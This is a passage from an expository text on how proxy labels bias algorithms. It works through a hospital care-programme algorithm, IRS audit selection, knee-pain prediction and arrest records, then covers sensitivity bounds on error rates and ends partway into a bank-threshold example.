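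For *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (2019), Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment. The Society of Actuaries had earlier evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. A manufacturer that switched to a health label could have expected to do worse in such a comparison.

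### A diagnosis also requires a doctor

The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnoses, which require seeing a doctor, so the replacement label is also a proxy and has some of the same weakness as cost. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits per year, 4.3 compared with 4.9. Suppose a patient has four chronic conditions but rarely sees a doctor and has only three of them on record. A model that predicts recorded conditions will tend to rank this patient too low, though perhaps not as low as a model that predicts spending would.

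If doctors miss more conditions in Black patients, the true gap at the 97th percentile is wider than the recorded 4.8 to 3.8, and a label that measured health perfectly might select more Black patients than the 26.7% in the experiment. The direction of the error is uncertain, though, because Black patients also made nearly twice as many emergency visits, which can produce diagnoses.

Obermeyer and colleagues could partly check for this problem using laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients', and their HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. They also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol. These readings don't depend on whether a doctor entered a diagnosis, but someone has to take them, so they still leave out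 patients who never come in.

Diagnoses and laboratory results have different weaknesses, but both show that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, which is strong evidence against the cost label. The support for counting chronic conditions instead is weaker, because the count gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. The justification for using the count also depends on the sickest patients benefiting most from the programme, which the label experiment did not test.

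### Tax audits: whether people underpay, or by how much

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits roughly one tax return in 200. Since the 1970s it has used statistical models to help find returns that understate the tax due. Such a model can predict either whether a taxpayer has underpaid or by how much, and the two predictions lead to audits of very different people.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, compared the two labels using about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014. For research purposes, the IRS had chosen the taxpayers at random within categories of return and examined their returns almost line by line. This gave the researchers outcomes for a representative sample, without the selective labels that ordinary audits produce. They trained some models to predict whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200 and others to predict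 the amount underpaid. They then simulated auditing the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest predictions, the average audit rate in those years.

| Model | Label | Underpaid tax found | Audits that found no significant error | Overlap with the ideal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Whether | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | 9% |
| Random forest | Whether | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | 0% |
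| Gradient boosting | Whether | $4.1 billion | 4.2% | 0% |
| Random forest | How much | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | 23% |
| Gradient boosting | How much | $10.2 billion | 20.0% | 22% |

The ideal selection is the taxpayers who underpaid the most, and auditing them would have found $29.4 billion. Linear discriminant analysis is a simple method similar to the one the IRS has used in the past. Random forests and gradient boosting are more flexible and combine many decision trees.

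The flexible models were very good at predicting whether someone had underpaid. Only about 4% of their audits would have been of taxpayers who had not significantly underpaid. But they found less money than the simple model and selected almost none of the people who had underpaid the most. The random forest mostly selected people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and nobody from the top fifth. When Black and colleagues trained the same kind of model to predict the amount underpaid, audits shifted towards people with high incomes and the money found more than tripled.

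The random audits show that people with higher incomes are more likely to underpay and that the top tenth underpay by the most. Black and colleagues suggest that the classifiers still tend to select people with lower incomes because underpayment there is easier to predict. Suppose one taxpayer has a 95% chance of owing another $500, and a richer taxpayer has a 40% chance of owing another $30,000. A model that predicts whether people underpay would rank the first taxpayer higher, while a model that predicts the amount would rank the second higher, because the expected underpayment is $12,000, compared with $475 for the first.

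Black and colleagues also tried to correct the random forest with fairness constraints, without changing the label. Training it to have equal true positive rates across income groups moved some audits towards higher incomes but reduced the underpaid tax found from $3.1 billion to $0.7 billion. In this case, changing the label did more to align audits with actual underpayment and also increased revenue.

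The advantage depends on how the IRS limits its audits. The simulations above fixed the number of audits, but audits of the rich are expensive. The researchers estimate that an audit in the top tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest kind. Suppose that auditing the first taxpayer in the example costs $20 and auditing the second costs $820. Each dollar spent would then bring in about $24 from the first taxpayer and $15 from the second.

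Black and colleagues compared two random forests under a fixed audit budget of $125 million, one trained on whether people underpay and the other on the amount. When they selected people in order of the models' predictions, audits based on the first model found $3.7 billion and audits based on the second found $2.2 billion. When they instead ranked people by expected return per dollar spent, the totals rose to $19.0 billion and $21.1 billion, but both models selected almost exclusively people with low incomes, so the choice of label made little difference to who was audited.

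Low-income audits are cheap partly because the IRS usually just sends a letter asking for documents and treats a missing reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of such audits among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. In up to 75% of cases, the IRS recorded an error because of a missing reply, undeliverable mail or an insufficient response. A model trained on these records would partly predict who fails to answer letters. The random audits are a better source of labels, although earlier research found that even they miss some evasion by people with high incomes.

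### Tax audits: which errors count

Income is not the only way in which audits are unequal. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year to find out whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability $b_i$ that each taxpayer was Black from the person's name and neighbourhood. Writing $D_i = 1$ if the IRS audited taxpayer $i$, one estimate of the gap in audit rates is

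$$\frac{\sum_i b_i D_i}{\sum_i b_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-b_i)\, D_i}{\sum_i (1-b_i)}$$

This is the difference between two weighted averages, in which a taxpayer with a 70% chance of being Black counts as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This estimate is too small if Black taxpayers face more audits than other people with the same $b_i$. A second estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to audit rates against $b_i$. It is too large if people with higher values of $b_i$ face more audits than others of the same race. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and found that both conditions held. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates.

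The estimates imply that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers with low and moderate incomes. By the first estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. The gap remained among people who had underpaid by similar amounts, so larger errors by Black claimants do not explain it.

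Elzayn and colleagues then used the random audits to simulate different ways of choosing claimants for audit, keeping the overall audit rate for claimants at 1.45%. One label was the total tax a person had underpaid. The other was only the part that came from overclaiming refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. For each label, they ranked people by a random forest's predictions and also by the true amounts.

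| How claimants are chosen for audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| True overclaimed credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted total underpayment | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| True total underpayment | 0.74% | 1.63% |

In tax audits, changing the label reversed the racial disparity in selection. A model that predicts overclaimed credits selects Black claimants more than twice as often as others, while a model that predicts total underpayment selects them about a quarter as often as others. Audits chosen by the second model also find more money, an average of $10,164 per return compared with $5,952 for the first.

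This is because the two labels pick up different mistakes. Large credit errors usually involve children whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. About 27% of Black claimants had such an error, compared with 16% of others. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates contribute to the difference, because someone who lives with an unmarried partner generally can't claim the partner's child, even if they help support the child. The largest total underpayments come from people who hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately non-Black.

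The IRS keeps its selection process confidential, so the simulation can't prove that the label caused the real disparity. But the IRS selects about three quarters of its audits of claimants through a programme that, according to public documents, looks for people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model built for the same purpose produces audit rates close to the real ones.

The label explains only part of the gap. Selecting people by their true overclaimed credits gives a difference in selection rates of about 1.1 percentage points between Black and other claimants, and using predictions instead raises it to about 1.8. Elzayn and colleagues find that the prediction errors differ between the two groups. One possible source is missing information in the birth certificates that the IRS uses to check family relationships. The father's details are missing for 54% of the children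 claimed by Black taxpayers and 37% of those claimed by others, which makes it harder to confirm that a Black father is entitled to his claim.

Predicting whether people underpay, instead of how much, had a large effect on the incomes of those selected but no consistent effect on racial disparity. The type of error the label counted mattered more for race. When Elzayn and colleagues predicted whether errors exceeded $100 instead of their size, Black claimants' audit rate rose relative to others' if the label was total underpayment and fell if it was overclaimed credits.

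Switching to total underpayment would also raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Auditing one of them costs about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to audit fewer claimants in the short term because it has a limited number of trained examiners. Elzayn and colleagues report that the IRS plans to study whether it can do more business audits by post. Bloomberg Law's opinion article *IRS Racial Audit Disparities Need Accountability to Be Resolved* reports that the IRS has also committed to re-evaluating what caused the disparity. The article argues that adjusting the algorithm is not enough and that the agency should explain publicly what went wrong.

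### Knee pain: the radiologist's grade or the patient's report

In the hospital and tax cases, the labels came from administrative records or audits. For knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, the usual measure of severity is a radiologist's judgement of an X-ray, given as a Kellgren–Lawrence grade from 0 to 4. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients in the United States report much more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, and many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from causes outside the knee, such as stress.

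Another possibility is that the grade misses damage that causes pain. To test this, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used 36,369 observations from 4,172 people who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and set aside about a third of the patients for testing. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* contrasts this work with the study of the care programme, because the researchers built this algorithm specifically to remedy a disparity.

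On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Among patients with the same grade from a radiologist, the gap was 9.7 points, or 9% smaller. Among patients with the same prediction from the network, it was 6.1 points, or 43% smaller. The network's predictions also explained more of the variation in pain among individuals than the grades did, but still only 16%, compared with 10%.

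The new measure could affect who gets a knee replacement, because surgeons are more likely to offer one to patients whose X-rays show severe disease. The researchers simulated a rule under which a knee would be considered for surgery if the patient reported severe pain and the X-ray showed severe disease. When they measured disease by the radiologist's grade, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they used the network's prediction instead, with the cut-off set to classify the same total number of knees as severe, 22% qualified. The researchers did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit from an operation.

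Reported pain also has weaknesses as a label. UNC School of Medicine's *Drs. Amanda Nelson, Kelli Allen Comment on a Study* relays the caution that reducing disparities in pain will also require attention to psychological and social factors, including stress caused by racism. The network received only X-rays, so it could learn only the part of pain that shows up in an image. If it had also received information about patients' lives, it might have learned the psychological and social factors too and counted them as knee damage.

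Despite this restriction, an X-ray might contain clues to a patient's race, and a network could use them to predict more pain for Black patients whatever the state of their knees. Among patients of the same race, the network still predicted pain better than the grade did, so it must have learned something besides race, though racial clues may also have contributed. The researchers could not identify which features of the knee the network was using.

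The comparison is also less clean than the label experiment at the hospital, because it changed more than the label. A person assigned the grades, while the pain predictions came from a neural network that also learned from the radiologists' readings during training. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did. Networks trained on equally large samples that included Black patients accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The label helped even without Black patients in the training data, but about two thirds of the improvement over the grade depended on including them.

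### Different problems with the label

None of the models in the hospital and tax experiments used race as an input, yet changing the label greatly altered the racial or economic make-up of the selected group. Whether the change selected more or fewer Black people depended on what the old label missed. Spending and X-ray grades understated the needs of Black patients, so more of them would be offered care under better labels. Overclaimed credits left out the hidden business income of other taxpayers, so fewer Black claimants would be audited under a broader label. All of these results come from applying new rules to old records, and the researchers did not follow patients or taxpayers whom an organisation had selected using the new label.

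The cases also involve different kinds of error. At the hospital, cost was a poor record of the target outcome, and laboratory results could help show this. The X-ray grade has a similar problem if the aim is to find the damage that causes pain. In both cases, better measurement can bring the label closer to what the decision is meant to act on.

Better measurement would not settle the dispute about tax audits, because the random audits already record both overclaimed credits and total underpayment, and a model can predict either. Total underpayment is the natural choice if the IRS wants to recover as much tax as possible. But the government has designated the credits a high priority because it often pays them in error, and an agency could decide to concentrate on those payments even if it recovered less money. Elzayn and colleagues note that Congress does not require the IRS to put credit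 errors ahead of other underpayment, so the agency could choose a different label without a change in the law.

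## How far can a wrong label distort measured error rates and group gaps?

In the hospital and tax cases, researchers had a second record to compare with the label. Auditors often have only the label and a rough idea of how many positives it misses. They can use these to calculate a range for the true error rates, but the range may be wide because the true rates depend on how many of the missed positives the rule selected.

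### Two groups that look alike on the label

Suppose a health system uses a score to decide which patients to offer places on a care programme. The patients are in two groups of 1,000, and 400 in each group are seriously ill. The records identify all 400 in group A but only 300 in group B. The other 100 are *hidden positives*, people who are ill but have a negative label.

| | Group A | Group B |
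|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill, selected | 320 | 240 |
| Recorded as ill, not selected | 80 | 60 |
| Not recorded as ill, selected | 120 | 140 |
| Not recorded as ill, not selected | 480 | 560 |

Measured against the label, the rule selects 80% of the positives and 20% of the negatives in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is 73% in group A and 63% in group B. An auditor might conclude that the rule selects ill patients at the same rate in both groups and, if anything, selects too many patients from group B.

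The true rates depend on how many of the 100 hidden positives are among the 140 selected patients in group B who were not recorded as ill. Here are two possibilities:

| | Group A | Group B, on the label | Group B, if the rule selected 20 hidden positives | Group B, if the rule selected 80 hidden positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
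| Precision | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

If the rule selected 20 of the hidden positives, it selected them at the same rate as other patients without a recorded illness. This could happen if the hidden positives rarely see a doctor, so that neither the label nor the model's inputs contain any sign of their illness. An ill patient in group B then has a 65% chance of a place, compared with 80% in group A.

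If the rule selected 80, it recognised hidden positives at the same rate as recorded ones. This could happen if those patients' earlier claims showed the illness, but the later record was lost when they changed insurers. Ill patients then have the same chance of a place in both groups, but the precision gap reverses. Selected patients in group B are more likely to be ill than those in group A, so an auditor who took places from group B to equalise precision on the label would widen the true gap.

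Both possibilities produce exactly the same records, so a larger sample would not help the auditor choose between them.

### Bounds on the true rates

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate the full range of possible distortion in measured error rates and group gaps. This analysis shows how conclusions change as the assumed amount of label error grows. Fogliato and colleagues assume that the label misses some positives but never marks a negative as positive. For arrest data, this means assuming there are no wrongful arrests.

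Let $p_{yd}$ be the share of the group with label $y$ and decision $d$, so that $p_{01}$ is the share whom the rule selects despite a negative label. Let $\alpha$ be the hidden positives as a share of the whole group. The rule selects some of them, $\alpha_1$, and passes over the rest, $\alpha_0$. Counting the hidden positives correctly gives the true rates, marked with a star:

$$\text{FNR}^* = \frac{p_{10}+\alpha_0}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha} \qquad \text{FPR}^* = \frac{p_{01}-\alpha_1}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha} \qquad \text{PPV}^* = \frac{p_{11}+\alpha_1}{p_{01}+p_{11}}$$

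For a given $\alpha$, the denominators are fixed, and only the split between $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ is unknown. Each rate reaches its extremes when the rule selected all the hidden positives or none of them:

$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha} \le \text{FNR}^* \le \frac{p_{10}+\alpha}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha}$$

$$\frac{p_{01}-\alpha}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha} \le \text{FPR}^* \le \frac{p_{01}}{p_{00}+p_{01}-\alpha}$$

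$$\text{PPV} \le \text{PPV}^* \le \frac{p_{11}+\alpha}{p_{01}+p_{11}}$$

These extremes are possible as long as $\alpha$ is no larger than $p_{01}$ or $p_{00}$. In group B, $\alpha$ is 0.10, which gives:

| Group B | On the label | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.233 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

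All three rates depend on how many hidden positives the rule selected, so they can't vary independently. The false negative rate can be 0.40 only if the rule selected none of them, and the false positive rate must then be 0.233.

This link limits how the label can distort the measured rates. In group B, the true false negative rate is lower than the measured one only if the rule selected more than 80 of the 100 hidden positives, a higher share than it selected of the recorded positives. The true false positive rate is higher than the measured one only if the rule selected fewer than 20. Between 20 and 80, the measured rates overstate how well the rule finds ill patients and understate how well it passes over healthy ones.

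For group B to match group A's true false negative rate, the rule must have selected 80 hidden positives, but matching the false positive rate requires 20 and matching precision about 36. The rule therefore can't satisfy equalized odds on true illness, even though it does so on the label and both groups have the same true base rate. Each group has 400 ill patients, so equal error rates would mean selecting the same number from each, but the rule selects 440 from group A and 380 from group B. An auditor could work out that the true error rates differ without knowing who the hidden positives are.

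Assuming that the label misses ill patients at random gives a single answer instead of a range. The rule should then select hidden and recorded positives at the same rate, so the measured false negative rate is correct, and the true precision is the measured precision divided by the share of positives that the label records. In group B, this gives 0.63/0.75, or 0.84, as in the example where the rule selected 80. But random omission is a strong assumption when records are probably missing because of poor access to care, which also affects the model's inputs.

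### COMPAS with equal reoffending

Fogliato and colleagues applied the bounds to the COMPAS data from Broward County. Here, selection means a high-risk rating. The recorded recidivism rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so many people expected that the error rates would be similar if the two groups really reoffended equally often.

To test this, the researchers assumed that the records were complete for Black defendants and that 12% of white defendants were hidden recidivists. Both groups then have a true reoffending rate of 51%, and about 24% of the white defendants who reoffended escaped arrest (0.12 divided by 0.51).

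Measured against the label, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23% and a false negative rate of 48%. With a hidden share of 12%, the formulas give a true false positive rate between roughly 4% and 29% and a true false negative rate between about 37% and 60%. Even 29% is well below the false positive rate for Black defendants, which was nearly twice the measured white rate. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the two groups' error rates would differ at this threshold whichever defendants were the hidden recidivists.

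Under most arrangements, the true gaps are wider than the measured ones. If COMPAS had rated between 23% and 52% of the hidden recidivists as high risk, white defendants' actual false positive rate would be lower than measured and their false negative rate higher. At least under these assumptions, unequal base rates alone cannot explain the gaps that ProPublica reported, because COMPAS rated a larger share of Black defendants as high risk, and assuming equal reoffending doesn't change those ratings.

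The missing records also make overall accuracy uncertain. COMPAS had an AUC of about 0.69 for both groups, which its developer cited as evidence of fairness. If hidden recidivists make up 5% of white defendants, the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If they make up 12%, the range is 0.51 to 0.84, from almost useless to very good. These extremes occur only if the hidden recidivists all have the lowest scores, or all have the highest, among people without a recorded arrest. Fogliato and colleagues think hidden recidivists are more likely to be spread across the scores, so the bounds are probably too wide.

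### Small errors and calibration tests

Calibration tests can be more fragile. A common test is whether race still helps predict rearrest once the score is known, and COMPAS passed it. Fogliato and colleagues find that COMPAS could fail the same test for reoffending if 4% of white defendants had reoffended without being rearrested. If 7% had, it would fail however those defendants were distributed across the scores.

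They also used a test that compares the groups separately at each of the ten COMPAS score levels. Twenty hidden white recidivists would be enough to make COMPAS fail if all were at level 8, where the recorded gap was already largest. When the researchers limited the number at each level to a tenth of the recorded recidivists there, it took 30. A failed test means that chance doesn't easily explain the gap, but the gap may still be too small to matter much to defendants. Both figures also come from the most damaging arrangements the researchers could find.

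A score that looks unfair can also turn out to be fair once hidden cases are counted. The researchers built a risk score from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. It overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest relative to Black offenders', as the state sentencing commission had found with its own tool. But if 3% to 13% of white offenders reoffended without being rearrested, the score could be calibrated for reoffending. If the share was above 13%, the score could underestimate white offenders' risk.

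Using the test that compares each score level, they found that 1,001 hidden recidivists among the 31,607 white offenders would be enough to achieve calibration. These 1,001 would be only 6.9% of all white recidivists, including the hidden ones. If the commission lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias, it would widen the racial difference in risk ratings, even though the bias might exist only in the arrest records.

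These results depend on $\alpha$, which cannot be determined from the data. Fogliato and colleagues tried two existing methods for estimating the share of recidivists missing from the COMPAS records. One gave 12% to 18% for white defendants, depending on the model, and the other gave about 55%. Both methods assume that some people are certain to reoffend, which is unrealistic. A credible figure has to come from outside evidence on how often offending leads to arrest.

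### Arrest is a different measure for each type of crime

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crime as the least biased measure of offending, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this using police records from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white, and calculated how many led to an arrest.

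Those records leave out crimes that nobody reported. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, accounted for them using a national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. The survey shows how the chance of a report varies with the victim, the offender and the circumstances. The researchers weighted each police record by the inverse of that chance, so if victims report a certain kind of robbery half the time, each recorded robbery of that kind counts as two.

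The table shows the share of offences that led to an arrest. The first two columns of figures come from the 16-state study. The last two come from the study that added unreported crimes, and that study used a somewhat different set of police records.

| Offence | Known to police, white offender | Known to police, Black offender | All offences, white offender | All offences, Black offender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
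| Murder | 73% | 67% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Rape or other sex offence | 27% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 17% | 9% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 34% | 25% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 22% | 18% |

For robbery and assault, arrests record a smaller share of Black offenders' crimes than of white offenders' crimes. If this pattern held in Broward County, the COMPAS reanalysis would have assigned the hidden violent recidivists to the wrong group. People who commit robbery are also much more likely to be arrested than people who commit sex offences, so a tool that predicts arrest will tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders. The estimates for sex offences are very uncertain, though, because victims report so few of them.

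Much of the racial gap in arrest rates comes from differences between places. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in and around Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each area, Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates, but combining the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee could therefore treat characteristics common among people in Memphis as signs of low risk, when they partly indicate a low chance of arrest.

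Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. The data can't separate these explanations. When the study that added unreported crimes adjusted for each incident's characteristics, the racial gap almost disappeared for every crime except robbery. But such adjustments are unreliable. The 16-state study found that white assault offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black ones, mainly when the victim was white. Fogliato and colleagues found the same gap mainly when the victim was Black.

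The gap is reversed for offences that police usually discover themselves. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) divided recorded marijuana incidents by the number of days of use reported in a national survey. In about 70% of 2,083 counties, the resulting enforcement rate was more than twice as high for Black people as for white people. They found similar disparities for drink-driving and public drunkenness.

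How the researchers measured offending made a large difference. Black users more often bought marijuana in public, where police are more likely to notice. When the researchers counted days of public purchase instead of days of use, the share of counties with at least a twofold gap fell to 28%. This adjustment makes sense if a court wants to know who breaks drug laws publicly, but not if it wants to know who breaks them at all, because public buying is then one reason arrest is a biased measure. People may also misreport their drug use, although Butcher and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the disparities.

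Speeding provides a more direct test because researchers can measure the offence itself. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) uses location records from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. The Becker Friedman Institute cautions that the result may not apply to other drivers or states.

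Police records understate Black people's offending relative to white people's for some offences and overstate it for others. A label that counts any new arrest combines both kinds of offence, so the direction of its total error depends on the mix. An auditor therefore can't use a single $\alpha$ for every crime or every city.

The figures in the table also can't be used directly as estimates of $\alpha$, because they count offences and $\alpha$ counts people. If each offence has a 20% chance of leading to arrest, someone who commits one offence has an 80% chance of avoiding arrest. Someone who commits five has only about a 33% chance, assuming the arrests are independent. Arrest records are therefore more likely to miss people who offend rarely.

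### Arrests in the score as well as the label

Risk tools usually calculate scores from past arrests or convictions, so uneven enforcement can affect the inputs as well as the label. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimated the effect on four risk scores, using the records of 10,000 people with a history of arrest in Harris County, Texas.

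They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar arrest records. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range, which suggests little bias. But if police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a Black person with three arrests may have committed fewer offences than a white person with three arrests.

Zilka and colleagues therefore estimated the offences that had not led to arrest. Suppose a group has 50 arrests for drug use, and surveys suggest that 5% of such offences lead to arrest. The group then committed about 1,000 offences, of which 950 are missing from the records. The researchers assigned such missing offences at random to people in the group, weighted towards those with more arrests for the same crime. When they compared people with similar total offending, the gaps grew to between 4.5 and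 10.7 points.

The gap grew less for the tool's score for violent arrests only than for its score for any new arrest. This fits the evidence that enforcement against Black people is most uneven for drug and driving offences. The gaps persisted when the researchers varied their assumptions, but half of the comparison is simulated, and the simulation applies national arrest rates to one county. The results for Hispanic people changed too much with the assumptions to support a firm conclusion. The simulation is better evidence that matching people on arrests can conceal a bias than of the exact size of that bias.

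### Several errors at once

The bounds for the two-group example cover only missing positives. Real data can also contain false positives and leave out part of the population. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method called *causal sensitivity analysis*. The auditor draws a causal diagram of how the errors arise and limits their size, for example to at most 5% of labels being wrong. A computer then searches the causal models that fit these assumptions and the data for the largest and smallest possible values of the fairness measure.

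On the COMPAS data, the method reproduced the bounds from the 2020 study. The bounds changed when the researchers assumed that all the errors were false records of reoffending. Assuming instead that a person's recorded characteristics had no direct effect on whether the label was wrong narrowed the ranges for precision and the false positive rate. It also reduced the range for the false negative rate to a single value, as random omission does in the two-group example. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption can give auditors false confidence in this way. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding others one at a time to see which affect the result most.

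Small errors in a dataset can together hide a large disparity. The researchers trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a widely used dataset for predicting income. They then allowed for up to 5% of the labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing. In the worst case, the disparity could be as large as the measure allows. The data alone can't rule out such a disparity, though this doesn't mean it is likely.

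Fawkes and colleagues also examined 14 datasets that researchers often use to test fairness methods. They checked each one for proxy labels, missing parts of the population, and other policies that affect the outcome, such as a lender's choice of interest rate, which affects who can repay. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three.

Across these datasets, demographic parity was the most robust criterion, largely because it does not use the outcome. Equalized odds was more fragile than equality of either error rate alone, because the researchers measured it by the larger of the two gaps. Predictive parity was the most fragile of all. The bounds suggest one reason. The range for precision has a width of

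$$\frac{\alpha}{p_{01}+p_{11}}$$

which is the hidden share divided by the share of people selected. In group B this is 0.10/0.38, or 26 percentage points. But a programme that selects only 3% of patients could have a range of 33 points even if hidden positives made up just 1% of the group. For the false negative rate, the same hidden share is divided by the true base rate, so that measure is most fragile when positives are rare.

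### What a second label can reveal

A second label can sometimes narrow the possibilities, as the count of chronic conditions did at the hospital. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, examine when calibration on a proxy label is evidence of calibration on the true outcome. They call a proxy unbiased if people with the same true outcome have the same chance of a positive label regardless of group. The label in the two-group example is biased because it records every ill patient in group A but only three quarters of those in group B.

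Suppose a proxy is unbiased and depends only on the true outcome and random noise. A score that is calibrated across groups on the true outcome must also be calibrated across groups on the proxy, so a score that fails on the proxy also fails on the true outcome. Passing on the proxy is weaker evidence, because noise can hide a gap. For example, suppose that among people with the same score, 60% of one group and 40% of another are ill. A poor test that comes back positive for 55% of ill people and 45% of healthy people would be positive for 51% of the first group and 49% of the second. In simulations by Mhasawade and colleagues, the noisier of two unbiased proxies showed a smaller gap.

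The logic reverses if the proxy is a cause of the true outcome. For example, a health system might use blood pressure as a proxy for a later stroke. If people with the same blood pressure had the same risk of stroke regardless of group, and the model's inputs affected that risk only through blood pressure, a score calibrated across groups on blood pressure would also be calibrated on strokes. Miscalibration on blood pressure would be weaker evidence of miscalibration on strokes.

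Mhasawade and colleagues show that a score calibrated on a biased proxy will generally be miscalibrated on the true outcome, although in unusual cases the effects can cancel out. They demonstrated this with the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released, treating cost as a biased proxy for health and the number of chronic conditions as an unbiased one.

When a model predicted cost without using race, white patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who saw only the costs might add race to the model to fix the gap. When the researchers did this, the cost gap almost disappeared, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. The model now lowered Black patients' scores to match their lower spending, so they had to be even sicker to reach the same score.

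This check requires at least one unbiased proxy, and the data can't show which proxy that is. Even the number of chronic conditions is a doubtful choice, since it depends on diagnoses.

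## Which fairness criteria still hold on the true outcome after training on a wrong label?

An auditor who checks an existing rule against a faulty label may misjudge the rule, but the audit doesn't change it. If developers use the faulty label to enforce a fairness criterion during training, the label's errors change who gets selected. The finished rule will satisfy the criterion on the label but may not satisfy it on the target outcome, depending on the criterion and the kind of error.

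### A bank with two thresholds

*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analyses a firm that accepts or rejects people from two groups, a and b. If the firm is a bank, $Y^*=1$ means that an applicant would repay a loan. An applicant in group $g$ with score $x$ would repay with probability $\gamma_g(x)$. This probability rises with the score, and at any given score it is no higher in group b, the disadvantaged group, than in group a. The bank accepts applicants in group $g$ who score at least $\theta_g$. It gains $u_+$ from each borrower who repays and loses $u_-$ on each who defaults.

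Without a fairness constraint, the bank accepts anyone whose chance of repaying is at least the break-even rate:

$$c = \frac{u_-}{u_+ + u_-}$$

If a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, $c$ is 10/11, or about 91%. With a fairness constraint, the bank uses the faulty data to choose the most profitable pair of thresholds that satisfies the criterion. Liao and Naghizadeh then apply the same thresholds to correct data and check whether the criterion still holds.

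### Three kinds of error

The table gives an invented example of 1,000 applicants from group b. In each of the last two columns, 100 of the 500 people who would repay are wrongly recorded as defaulters.

| Score band | Would repay | Would default | Recorded as repaying, if errors are random | Recorded as repaying, if errors fall on low scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 50 | 200 | 40 | 10 |
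| 2 | 100 | 150 | 80 | 40 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| 4 (highest) | 200 | 50 | 160 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 400 | 400 |

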